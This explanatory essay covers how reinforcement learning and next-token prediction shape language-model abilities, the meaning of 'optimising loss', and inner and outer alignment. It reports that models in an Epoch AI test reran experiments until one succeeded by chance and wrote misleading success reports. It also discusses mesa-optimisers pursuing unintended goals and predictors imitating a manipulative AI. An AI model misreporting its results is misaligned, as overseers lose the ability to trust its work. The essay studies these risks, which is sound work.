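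Training with a pass-or-fail reward made no progress, as expected from how GRPO calculates updates. Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for the fraction of test cases that a program passed. This helped for about 100 steps and then stalled, with hardly any programs fully correct. When they switched back to the pass-or-fail reward, the success rate stayed below 1% for about another 450 steps and then rose sharply. The final model solved all the test puzzles, which were new but of the same kind.

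No number of failures proves that a model could never have succeeded. Even 12,800 failures, from 128 attempts at each of 100 test puzzles, are compatible with a success rate of about one in 4,000. The starting model had also already been through post-training. Still, going from no successes to a perfect score is very different from what Yue and colleagues saw. Partial credit seems to have helped the model in the same way that easier examples helped the path-finding networks, by rewarding progress before it had a complete method.

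Other experiments look for new combinations of old skills, with mixed results:

- Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, trained models on a puzzle in which they combine given numbers to reach a target. The models went on to handle more numbers and expressions with shapes they had not met in training, though some shapes stayed hard.
- *Composition-RL* (2026) joined problems in pairs, so that the answer to one fed into the next. Training on pairs raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on chains of three from 40% to 69%, compared with ordinary reinforcement learning. This is average accuracy, so some of the gain may be reliability.
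- In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning extended chains of algebra problems to between three and five parts, but only if the model had first seen worked examples with two. Without those it didn't improve at all, even though it could do the individual parts.
- *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on separate mathematical skills, and they mostly failed when a problem needed two together. On problems that called for a new kind of strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings.

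### What the disagreement depends on

*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) offers the best explanation of why these results differ. The researchers wrote all the training data themselves, so they knew what it contained. They trained small models by prediction on word problems that took two to ten arithmetic operations, then applied reinforcement learning at different levels of difficulty. They counted a solution as correct only if every step was right.

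On problems with two to ten operations, reinforcement learning improved single attempts but not pass@128, as Yue and colleagues had found. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model solved only occasionally, raised pass@128 on those problems and on problems with 15 to 20, by as much as 42%. Training on much easier or much harder problems worked less well. The models also needed some earlier exposure to a problem's setting. Reinforcement learning could build on basic problems about a second kind of story if they made up 1% of the text the models learned to predict, but 0.1% was too little.

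On this account, standard mathematics tests show little new ability because the base models have already learned that material. Gains appear on problems just beyond what the model has learned, at its "edge of competence". This edge moves as the model improves, so a developer who keeps choosing slightly harder problems might achieve much larger gains than a single short experiment suggests.

Pass@k can also hide gains, because losses on other problems offset them in the total. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed individual problems during training. Some problems that the starting model had failed to solve in 256 attempts became solvable, while others stopped being solvable, so the total could fall even though the model had learned something. The choice of training problems matters so much because pass@256 barely changes when a model improves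 on problems it already solves fairly often. Raising the success rate on a problem from 12.5% to 100% leaves pass@256 at practically 100%, while raising it from 0.1% to 1% takes pass@256 from 23% to 92%. When the researchers restricted updates to the hardest problems, pass@256 rose above the base model's level on difficult tests.

*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in a different way. Models tended to keep using the base model's internal features and improved most on problems that were already easy. Learning hard problems extended the range of problems they could solve, but they forgot how to solve some easier ones.

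Results on tasks with many rounds of action give the sceptics less support. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) found that on one group of tasks, the base model did slightly better with one attempt, but the trained model overtook it at about four attempts and its lead grew to four percentage points at 64. That lead is small, but it is in the opposite direction from Yue and colleagues' results. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) also reports that trained models stay ahead as attempts increase, across several training methods and starting models. One possible reason, as in the 20-step example, is that repeated sampling can't make up for unreliable steps when there are enough of them.

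So reinforcement learning can extend what a model does, mostly by using skills learned from prediction in longer sequences and new combinations. The evidence that it produces new kinds of strategy is much weaker. Sun and colleagues' models, too, were weakest on problems that needed an unconventional solution. However, these experiments used small or medium-sized open models, and the companies behind the leading systems train on a far larger scale.

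### Better than the players in the data

Models can outperform the people who wrote their training data through prediction alone, as well as through reinforcement learning. The prediction objective doesn't limit them to human level, and *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) showed a trained predictor surpassing its sources in practice. The researchers trained small transformers to predict the next character in records of online chess games, using only games by players up to a chosen rating. The networks never received the rules or a picture of the board.

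| Highest-rated player in the training games | Model's approximate rating |
|---|---|
| 1000 | 1500 |
| 1300 | 1500 |
| 1500 | No gain over the players |

An advantage of 500 points is enormous in chess. It corresponds to an expected score of about 95% against the weaker player.

The gain appeared only when the software nearly always chose the model's most probable move. Suppose that many players face the same position, and each finds the best move 40% of the time and makes each of six different mistakes 10% of the time. A perfect predictor would give the moves these same probabilities. If the software samples from them, the model plays exactly as well as the players do. If it always takes the most likely move, the model plays the best move every time, because the players' mistakes are spread over six moves and each is less likely than the best one.

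Zhang and colleagues prove that, under simple assumptions, sampling from the predicted probabilities can't beat the best player in the data, because an average can't exceed its largest value. So the model gained its knowledge through prediction, and a setting outside the network improved its play. In the experiment, most of the benefit came from a few positions where a blunder would have badly hurt its chances.

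The gain is limited because averaging removes errors that differ between people but preserves those they share. If 60% of players fall into the same trap, a model that always takes the likeliest move falls into it every time. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500 player doesn't resemble a 2000 player who makes random mistakes. The stronger group's games were indeed less varied, at least in the common positions where the researchers could measure variety. They caution that a model's ability to remove errors isn't evidence that it can find solutions beyond any human expert.

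A checker removes this particular limit. A vote discards a correct answer that appears in 1% of attempts, but reinforcement learning with a checker can reward that answer and make it common. This may explain much of why models have improved so quickly at mathematics and programming, where many solutions are far easier to check than to find.

### Models that have never read about the future

A stricter test of what a model can discover through prediction would be to train it only on text from before a certain date, then ask it for something that people worked out later. A model trained on text up to 1913 could not have read about Einstein's general theory of relativity, which appeared in 1915. Researchers have begun to build suitable models. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) measures how well such models predict descriptions of 2,344 historical events, and finds that their predictions start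 to get worse for events around the cut-off date. It also tests whether the models can recall later events, which would suggest that modern text had slipped into the training data.

*Lüshi-1840* (2026) does something similar for classical Chinese, using annals that historians compiled after 1840. Its model predicted the later years worse, but so did other models of old text, including some whose training data didn't stop in 1840. Poor prediction of later events is therefore weak evidence that a cut-off has worked.

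Both projects test whether a model lacks knowledge from after its cutoff date, which must be established before testing whether it can work out a later discovery. Neither project runs that second test, and there appears to be no published result from one. A failure would be hard to interpret because far less text survives from before 1913 than today's leading models train on. It might reflect the shortage of training text more than the limits of learning by prediction.

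### Work that nobody can check automatically

Given the role of checkable answers, we would expect models' abilities to be uneven, and several researchers report that they are. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks where success is easy to verify and its performance on open-ended ones. Part of their evidence is the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, in which all three took part. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing for each research question. The original human authors then graded the two resulting papers and rejected both, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

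The agents proposed directions close to those the human researchers had taken, then tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as findings. They abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and spent less than half of their budget for model use. When other AI systems reviewed the work and pointed out flaws in the research design, the agents mostly added caveats. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same outcome. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and two projects are a small sample. The results show a large gap in mid-2026 but can't show that it is growing.

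In November 2026, the evaluation group METR reported on a broader set of tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but METR's staff judged that none of the evaluations designed by models were useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

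One explanation is that reinforcement learning needs a quick, reliable reward, which choosing a research direction doesn't provide. Another is that published papers seldom record the abandoned ideas and changes of mind that led to them, so a model can learn little about making such choices by predicting the papers. Both explanations could be true, and the available evidence doesn't distinguish between them.

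Open-endedness can't be the full explanation, however. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test with a numerical score. Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a post-training method as good as a recent human-designed one, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper describing the human method, so this was also a small version of the cut-off test, although both had been through reinforcement learning. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access.

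Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement after the researchers adjusted for its slower training, apparently by copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both reran nearly identical experiments until one scored better by chance, and both wrote misleading reports of success. The models could score their ideas, but each test took a long training run, so they got far less feedback than they would on a mathematics problem.

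Epoch AI then tried newer models whose training data probably included the human paper. GPT-6 Astra did best, using a method based on a partial reconstruction of the published one, but fell short of the original result. Claude Fable 5.1 started to rebuild the method and stopped after several failed experiments. Owen and Bye conclude that models have trouble both thinking of such ideas and carrying them out, though they add that models from a year earlier would have scored far worse than recent ones.

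## What does it tell us to say that a model optimises its loss?

The phrase "it optimises its loss" conflates claims about a language model's history, behaviour and motive. People use it to explain both the strengths and the weaknesses of these models. Some mean that a model can't be doing anything as interesting as reasoning, while others are warning that it will pursue low loss single-mindedly. The phrase doesn't support either conclusion because it doesn't separate the three claims.

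"A model optimises its loss" can be a claim about the model's history, behaviour or motive. The historical claim is that gradient descent changed the network's parameters in whatever direction lowered the loss. The behavioural claim is that the network gives high probability to the tokens that actually follow, at least on text like its training data. The claim about motive is that the network represents its own loss in some way and chooses outputs because they would lower it.

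Every trained language model was trained to reduce its loss, including GPT-3 and the smaller version that failed half of the two-digit additions, so this fact can't explain why one model can do something that another can't. We also can't infer a limit on what any of them can do from it, unless we also know something about the network's size, data or design.

The claim about behaviour is more informative, but only once we know how low the loss is and on which text. Even then, loss per token can mislead. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which makes their loss per token look lower. Suppose two models each need 1,000 bits to encode a page. If one splits the page into 500 tokens and the other into 625, their losses are 2 and 1.6 bits per token respectively, although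 they predict the page equally well.

Neither a model's training history nor its behaviour shows that it aims to reduce its loss. An n-gram model, for example, is a table of counts and can't aim at anything, yet it can have the lowest loss possible for the short context it uses.

### Which loss?

It is surprisingly hard to say what GPT-3's objective was. There are at least four candidates:

- Predict the next word.
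- Predict the next word, supposing that the text is typical of the internet in 2019.
- Predict the next word, supposing that the text is a random draw from the training corpus, with each part weighted as the developers weighted it.
- Do the same, but leave out the passages that the training run never reached.

These wordings are equivalent on the text that GPT-3 was trained on, but they differ on other text. Suppose someone in 2026 types "The latest iPhone is the". If the objective is to predict the next word, a good prediction names the newest model in 2026. If the objective is to predict the next word of a web page from 2019, a good prediction is "11". The two wordings that mention the corpus give no answer unless the corpus contains the prompt, because a text outside the corpus has no chance of being drawn.

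GPT-3 therefore cannot do badly on anything new under the wordings that describe its training most exactly. It can fail under the simplest wording, but that wording goes well beyond anything the engineers computed. If GPT-3 answers "11", we can call that a success or a failure at its objective, and nothing in the training run determines which is correct. We could ask what kind of model the developers wanted, and why they expected this training to produce it, instead of looking for the true objective.

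The word "loss" is also ambiguous. In "the loss updated the network", it means a calculation that a computer carried out during training. In "the loss is a smooth function of the predicted probabilities", it means a mathematical function, which has its properties whether or not anyone computes it. Both uses are clear enough.

"We need a loss that captures good novel-writing" could mean a loss that is low only when somebody has written a good novel, or any loss that happens to produce a model that writes good novels when asked. Predictive loss on ordinary web text is obviously not the first kind, but it might turn out to be the second.

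The claim that a model "wants to minimise its loss" could describe at least two different desires. The model might want a number in a computer's memory to be low, in which case overwriting the number with zero would satisfy it. Or it might want its predictions to match the text, and then overwriting the number would achieve nothing. The two desires lead to the same behaviour as long as nobody tampers with the memory.

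### Everything optimises something

One could reply that even if we can't name the objective exactly, the network must be optimising something. That is true, but only because it is true of everything. Take any system, and write π(h) for what it does after a history h. Then define a utility function over its possible actions a:

U(h, a) = 1 if a = π(h), and 0 otherwise

We can define a utility function that gives the highest score to whatever a system actually does. Under such a function, any system gets the highest possible utility at every step, including a stone or a broken calculator that answers 7 to every sum.

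Every language model predicts text sampled from itself as well as possible, because its probabilities have zero divergence from the distribution of that text. For example, a network that gives each of 50,000 tokens the same probability has the lowest possible loss on random strings of those tokens, about 15.6 bits per token.

We can write down U only if we already know what the system does in every situation, so we can't use U to predict what it will do. The claim that a model optimises its predictive loss is better because it can turn out wrong, since the engineers choose the formula before they see the behaviour. It loses this advantage if, after every surprise, someone decides that the model must have been optimising something slightly different.

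### Equal loss, unequal ability

Saying that a model optimises its loss during training doesn't tell us which method it has learned. Suppose a network trains on half of the 10,000 possible sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. It could store the answers in a table, or it could learn to add the digits and carry. Both methods can give every right answer in training a probability of 1, for a loss of zero. On the other half of the sums, the carrying procedure still has zero loss, but a table that guesses evenly among the 199 possible totals has a loss of about 7.6 bits per sum.

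Testing on new sums exposes this table, but a large enough table would pass any test. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, now usually called Blockhead, that stored a sensible reply to anything a judge might ask. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) report a consensus among philosophers that such a machine would not be intelligent, although its behaviour would look exactly like an intelligent person's. They treat "language models are Blockheads" as a null hypothesis and argue that the evidence refutes it. Low loss can't be part of that evidence, since a large enough store of text would have low loss too.

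Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, found the same kind of gap between trained networks. They generated sentences from an artificial grammar, which let them calculate the lowest possible loss, 3.196. They trained networks with 235 million parameters to fill in missing tokens, a task similar to predicting the next one. They then trained a simple classifier to predict hidden parts of each sentence's grammatical structure from the networks' activations.

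| Source of the representation | Loss | Accuracy, task A | Accuracy, task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Sabotaged training | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Table of exact probabilities | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

For the sabotaged network, the researchers added a training term that made its activations less useful for such tasks while leaving the loss almost unchanged. The table, which represents each sentence only by the correct probabilities for its missing tokens, did worst despite having the lowest possible loss.

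Liu and colleagues also saw ordinary networks keep improving at these tasks after their loss had stopped falling. They explain that single examples keep pushing the parameters around even at the lowest loss, just as each heads or tails would still push a model that correctly gives both a 50% chance. They prove that, under certain assumptions, these pushes move a network along the set of equally good solutions towards flatter ones, where small changes to the parameters barely raise the loss. By their measure, the sabotaged network's solution was more than twice as sharp as the ordinary network's. For a toy language of matching brackets, they also prove that the flattest solution counts the brackets, although a network can fill the gaps just as well with a mass of random features. If they are right, the useful structure came from the training procedure, and the loss alone would not have selected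 it.

These examples used artificial languages and networks with losses very close to the minimum, and one network had been deliberately sabotaged. But smaller gaps appear in ordinary language models. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) trained billion-parameter versions of OLMo-2, an open model, with different amounts of weight decay. The version with the lowest loss, 2.609, did worse after fine-tuning than versions with losses of 2.621 and 2.706, apparently because stronger weight decay made those versions easier to retrain. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) compares a network of 64 wide layers with one of 256 narrow layers, trained on the same 250 billion tokens. The wide network had a clearly lower training loss but did slightly worse on tests.

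One reason for such mismatches is that the loss depends on confidence as well as on being right. Suppose two models answer ten questions, each with two possible answers. The first model gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 every time, so it gets all ten right, with an average loss of 0.74 bits. The second gives the right answer a probability of 0.95 on nine questions and 0.4 on the tenth. It gets one wrong, but its average loss is lower, at 0.20 bits. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) analyses this trade-off in general and concludes that choosing the model with the lower perplexity won't always select the more accurate one.

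The average loss also hides how a model's chances of success vary between problems, which matters for later training. Suppose two problems have one acceptable solution each. Model A gives each solution a probability of 1 in 1,024, a loss of 10 bits on both. Model B gives one solution a probability of 1 in 2 and the other about 1 in 524,000, losses of 1 bit and 19 bits, so its average is also 10. With 4,000 attempts at each problem, model A has a 98% chance of solving each one, while model B has less than a 1% chance on its weak problem. Reinforcement learning would have something to reward on both problems with model A, but probably on only one with model B. *The Coverage Principle* (Block, 2025) defines coverage as the probability that a base model puts on good responses, and argues that it determines whether post-training can succeed. The paper's main result is more favourable to prediction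 than this example suggests, because it shows that next-token training tends to improve coverage even where the loss is a poor guide.

There is also direct evidence that models with equal loss can have equal ability. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, kept the corpus, tokenisation and network design fixed, and varied only model size and the amount of training data. Models with the same loss did equally well on a range of tasks. On some tasks, every model performed no better than chance until its loss fell below a threshold.

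This conflicts with one finding by Liu and colleagues, that larger networks did better than smaller ones at the same loss. The most likely explanation is that their networks were so close to the minimum loss that differences between them could barely affect it. In most of the other cases where loss and ability didn't match, the models also differed in their training settings or shape. So loss seems to predict ability well among models built with the same recipe, but much less well across recipes. Even within a recipe, it may not rank models exactly. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compares eight small models and finds that lower loss goes with better test scores overall, although the model with the lowest loss did not have the highest score.

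Deployed systems differ far more at equal loss, because post-training optimises for other objectives. *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (极客慢生活, 2026), a Chinese column on Kaplan's figures, notes that GPT-4.5 had a lower predictive loss than o3 (0.876 against about 0.90) but also a lower capability score (137 against 149). *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) observes that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and concludes that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from later training. For these systems, it isn't clear which quantity "its loss" refers to.

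### Confusing levels

The mistake in "it's just optimising its loss" is often the word "just". Millière and Buckner use the term "Redescription Fallacy" for concluding that a system can't have some more impressive ability because it can be described in humble terms, such as statistical calculation or next-token prediction. By the same reasoning, a piano couldn't produce harmony because it is a set of hammers striking strings, and a brain couldn't think because it is a mass of cells firing.

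An argument that a system can't do something because it fits a certain description needs evidence that systems fitting that description can't do it. Such evidence sometimes exists. For example, an n-gram model that sees only the words "city in" can't take into account that the sentence is about London. But the description "predicts the next token" doesn't limit how a model calculates its prediction. This doesn't show that language models do reason. Millière and Buckner think that would take evidence about a trained model's behaviour and internal workings, because its design, size, data and objective often can't settle the matter.

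Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, ask why people who want the most reductive description stop at token prediction, when they could go further and say that a model only multiplies numbers. Their answer is that engineers adjusted the multiplication until it predicted tokens, which made prediction its function. But functions can change. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy once its makers started adding colours and moulds for children. WD-40 was designed to displace water from machine parts. Many people use it as a lubricant, but its makers never reworked the basic product for that purpose, so Grzankowski and colleagues say it is still just a water displacer. Language models are like Play-Doh, because post-training reworks them to answer questions and give advice.

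This is a good argument about what assistants are for, but a weaker one about what models can do, because a system can have abilities outside its function. It also doesn't cover base models, which have had no further training after pretraining. By this standard, GPT-3 in 2020 was "just" a next-token predictor, and it could still add.

Their other argument is that describing models as token predictors doesn't explain why they have different abilities. If one model is trained to answer questions about baseball and another to give baking advice, only the second can explain how to whisk an egg, even though both predict tokens. Grzankowski and colleagues compare this to the "gene's-eye view" in biology, which holds that natural selection acts only on genes. Critics of that view point out that genes are copied from one generation to the next, but whole organisms are what live or die, so biologists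 have to study both. Similarly, a model produces text token by token, but to explain why the text makes sense, we have to describe the larger structures the model has learned.

They support the comparison with a formal link between evolution and reinforcement learning. Suppose a learner chooses between two responses, and one earns twice as much as the other. If x is the share of choices that go to the better response, a simple learning rule changes it to

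x ← 2x / (2x + (1 − x))

so that a share of 50% becomes 67%, then 80%. The same equation describes a population in which one type has twice as many offspring. The link fits post-training better than prediction training, in which a model doesn't try out responses at all.

Scott Alexander's 2026 Astral Codex Ten post *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* makes the comparison with evolution more directly. Evolution selected our ancestors for survival and reproduction, but a person doing a maths problem isn't thinking about either. A monk can even use a brain that evolved for reproduction to take a vow of celibacy. Biologists summarise this by saying that organisms carry out the adaptations they inherited and don't calculate how to maximise their number of descendants. In the same way, training by prediction can produce a network whose internal steps look nothing like a search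 for the most likely token. Alexander's example is the mechanism that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to predict line breaks.

The main objection to comparing evolution with gradient descent is that they act on different things. Evolution selected genomes, and a genome is too small to specify most of what an adult knows. It specifies a brain that learns from experience. Gradient descent adjusts the finished network's parameters directly. Alexander accepts that the comparison is slightly off for this reason. Evolution corresponds more closely to the company that designs the model, and prediction training to learning within a single life. According to a theory called predictive coding, the brain learns largely by predicting what its senses will register next. A child might learn addition partly by predicting what the teacher will say after "three plus three is". If the theory is right, people are predictors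 too, and that label doesn't distinguish us from language models.

How much the objection matters depends on what the comparison is meant to prove. Evolution's indirect control over brains may explain why people aren't interested in maximising their number of descendants. If so, their lack of interest is weak evidence about whether a network, which training shapes directly, would come to care about its loss. But the argument about levels needs only one case, such as human arithmetic, in which a process selects by one measure and produces something whose inner workings don't refer to that measure.

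### What the objective does predict

We can still predict some of a model's behaviour from its objective. Suppose that 70% of texts continue a sentence with a certain word, and the rest with one other word. As with the coin toss, the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match these shares. An overconfident model only has to become less confident to get there, and training on each wrong prediction pushes it that way. We can therefore expect a base model to be well calibrated on text like its training data, meaning that tokens it gives a probability of 70% are right about 70% of the time.

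If training instead gave a reward of 1 for naming the right word and 0 for a wrong one, it would push the model towards certainty. When one word is right 70% of the time and another 30%, a model that chose them in those proportions would average 0.58, while one that always chose the common word would average 0.70. Knowing the objective is informative here because two plausible objectives lead to different behaviour on the same data.

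The objective also helps predict errors. For example, GPT-4 had more trouble decoding unlikely sentences. The loss is useful for forecasting too. Kaplan has reservations about using it as a basis for limits on AI development, but agrees that it can forecast how strong a model will be after prediction training. Pachocki makes the strongest claim, that progress on compression is the main way surprising new capabilities emerge. In a passage that Davidmanheim quotes, Pachocki expects more such capabilities when OpenAI's models reach a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but says he doesn't know what they will be.

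That seems about right about what the loss can and can't forecast, but it rests on a fairly short record. Cotra and Denain put the fall in OpenAI's loss at about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and 0.156 a year since then, so most of the fall is recent. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. He doubts that it is, but notes that OpenAI admits to using only a small sample of text.

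To predict how a base model will continue a particular prompt, many people who work with these models combine the training objective with an estimate of the model's abilities. They ask which continuation a predictor with the same knowledge and reasoning ability would choose if it were trying to match the training data as well as it could. This explains GPT-3's "11" and its failure to factor large numbers. Most of the effort goes into estimating the model's knowledge and reasoning ability, which the objective doesn't specify.

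Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, explain why that estimate is always necessary. They use the name "Objective Satisfaction Assumption" for the common belief that a trained model actually achieves the best possible value of its objective. The amount by which its loss exceeds the minimum is the sum of three errors:

excess loss = approximation error + estimation error + optimisation error

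Approximation error arises because a network of limited size can't represent the perfect predictor. Estimation error arises because the training data is a finite sample, and optimisation error because training stops before it finds the best parameters. Suppose the perfect predictor has a loss of 1.90 bits on new text. The best network of a given size might have a loss of 1.95, the network of that size that best fits the training sample 2.00, and the network that training actually produces 2.10. The approximation error is then 0.05, the estimation error 0.05 and the optimisation error 0.10. In practice, none of the three is ever exactly zero, so "the model optimises its loss" is literally false of every real model.

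Showing that a model doesn't literally optimise its loss tells us little, though, since that would be true even of a model a millionth of a bit above the minimum. It matters more which cases the model gets wrong. Maier and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that learned to associate insects with leaves and fails when an insect appears on an unusual background, much as the rule "white means dog" fails on a white cat. They argue that such gaps will lead to loss of control over AI if developers keep optimising without limit. The three errors alone don't support that conclusion, which also needs premises about how gaps grow under optimisation pressure and what capable agents tend to seek.

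### When a goal is a useful description

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we can treat a system as having beliefs and goals whenever doing so helps us predict it. For example, a bear hibernates as if it believed that cold weather makes food scarce. We can use this description to guess what the bear might do as the climate changes, without looking inside the bear.

We can distinguish such a description from the trivial utility function by how much it compresses a record of behaviour. Suppose a chess player makes 10,000 moves, with about 30 legal moves to choose from each time. Listing the moves takes about 4.9 bits each, or 49,000 bits in total. If "plays to win, at roughly this strength" allows an observer to give each actual move a probability of one half, the list shrinks to 10,000 bits, plus the bits needed to state the rules and the goal. The function that assigns 1 to whatever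 the player did does not shorten the record, because it contains the whole list.

Besides compressing the past, the goal has to predict choices in situations that the observer hasn't seen. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) worked out how far this is possible under assumptions that favour the observer. They assume that the agent has a model of the world and always chooses what it expects to work best. They also assume that the observer knows what the agent is trying to achieve and has seen the results of every option in the familiar environment, where the agent's beliefs about those results are correct.

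In an example from Bellot and colleagues, an AI system chooses between two treatments. Treatment A works for 40% of patients and treatment B for 60%. Doctors then want to use the system for patients who also take a second drug, which gives all of them healthy blood pressure. Bellot and colleagues construct two models of the illness that fit all the existing data equally well. In one, A will work for 20% of these patients and B for 80%, while in the other, A will work for 80% and B for 40%. The system's past behaviour doesn't reveal which model it has learned, so we can't tell which treatment it will choose, even though we know exactly what it is optimising.

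They also prove when an observer can rule a choice out. In the simplest case, write z for the new condition, P(z) for how often it occurred naturally in the old environment, and S for a treatment's success rate when it did. The observer can be sure that the system won't choose A if

P(z) · S(B) > P(z) · S(A) + 1 − P(z)

The left side is B's lowest possible success rate, which it would have if it failed for everyone who didn't already have healthy blood pressure. The right side is A's highest possible success rate, which it would have if it worked for all of those people. In the example, 40% of patients already had healthy blood pressure, and among them B always worked and A worked half the time. The left side is then 0.4 and the right side is 0.8, so the observer can't rule out A. If 90% had already had healthy blood pressure, the two sides would be 0.9 and 0.55, and the observer could rule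 out A.

Knowing an agent's goal therefore helps most in conditions the agent has often met. With language models we are usually worse off than this observer, because we don't know the goal and can't assume the model always chooses well. But the result applies only to inferences from behaviour. Examining a network's internal workings might still show which model of the world it has learned.

Saying that a system "optimises X" is informative when we can state X without first listing what the system does, when X rules out some things the system might have done, and when the description still holds in cases where rival descriptions imply different behaviour. The small transformers trained on chess games between weak players are a convenient test. "It plays to win" and "it predicts what weak players do" imply the same move in every position where the players' favourite move is also the best one.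 They imply different moves where most of the players would fall into a trap. If the network gives the losing move a high probability there, it is predicting the players, which we could not have learned from its wins in other positions.

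## How do outer and inner alignment apply to a text predictor?

Outer alignment is the match between the objective that developers train a model on and what they want. Inner alignment is the match between that training objective and any objective the trained model pursues. Both terms come from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), whose main examples are systems that act, such as a program finding its way through a maze. The terms fit a text predictor less neatly, because developers don't want low prediction error for its own sake and the network may not pursue any objective.

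### An optimiser made by an optimiser

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimiser if it searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. Gradient descent is an optimiser because it searches for parameters with a low loss. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it isn't an optimiser because its designer did all the searching. Whether a network is an optimiser therefore depends on how it works inside, and we can't tell just from what it achieves.

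Training could produce a network that runs a search of its own. One reason to expect this, given by Hanada, is that planning can work better than memorising a good output for each situation when a model must handle very varied inputs. Such a network is called a mesa-optimiser ("mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta"). The base objective, which developers write down, is the one the training procedure uses to choose between networks. For a text predictor, this is predictive loss. The mesa-objective, which nobody writes down, is the one the network uses to choose between its own outputs. The outer alignment problem is to close the gap between the base objective and the developers' intentions, and the inner alignment problem is to close the gap between the mesa-objective and the base objective.

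In the paper's toy example, developers reward an agent for reaching doors in a maze, and every door in training happens to be red. An agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things get the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, the second agent will navigate skilfully to the wrong place. This is more worrying than a classifier mistaking a white cat for a dog, because the agent is still competent but pursues something nobody intended.

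In this strict sense, only an optimiser can have an inner alignment problem. A network that runs no search can behave terribly without being inner misaligned. Many writers, including Hubinger, now use the term for any case in which training fails to produce the kind of model the developers wanted. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) states in a footnote that its usage departs from the 2019 definitions, and that those definitions don't really apply to predictors.

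### What a perfect predictor would write

Outer alignment fails fairly obviously for pure prediction. A perfect predictor would repeat common falsehoods and continue a fraudster's email or a terrorist's manifesto as the original writer would, and none of this would raise its loss.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* describes a less obvious danger, which arises when users ask for something unusually good. To continue a text well, a predictor has to consider who might have written it. In 1990, an exceptionally strong game of chess must have come from exceptional human players. By 2022, a strong enough game had almost certainly come from a computer. The same inference applies to documents:

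P(AI | text) / P(human | text) = [P(text | AI) / P(text | human)] · [P(AI) / P(human)]

Suppose a user asks for a complete solution to the problem of AI alignment. The predictor assigns a probability of 1 in 1,000 that a document on this subject was written by a very capable, manipulative AI. Such an AI would produce a convincing solution in one document out of 100, while human authors would produce one in a million. The odds are then about 10 to 1 that a convincing solution comes from the manipulative AI, so the predictor outputs its best prediction of what that AI would write. This can happen even if the training data contains no such AI, because the model only has to assign some probability to one existing. The model also needn't be superhuman for its answer to be unsafe, since even a person doing their best to write what a malicious superintelligence would write would give advice you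 shouldn't follow.

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues saw a small sign of this in GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model. It ended an article titled "The future of AI" by saying that an AI writer had written it. The example is only suggestive because, as they note, post-training may have taught the model to describe itself as an AI. When they gave GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it wrote that there is no single solution, which is a fair guess at what an article with that title would say. When they added that the document was a technical report from the research group ARC, it announced a full solution. They could not tell in either case whether they had got the model's best attempt.

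If a model identifies the text it is continuing as its own, the aim of predicting accurately no longer rules out any continuation. Whatever the model writes next becomes the next part of the text, so any prediction it makes is correct.

### Three ways to predict well

Now suppose that a network predicts text extremely well, and ask what it might be doing.

The trained network might have no objective. It could be a large collection of learned procedures, like the ones Claude 3.5 Haiku has for adding numbers and counting characters, each used when the input requires it. Or it could infer what is probably happening in the world and what people would write about it, without choosing its output to bring about any result. In the strict sense, a network without an objective is neither inner aligned nor inner misaligned.

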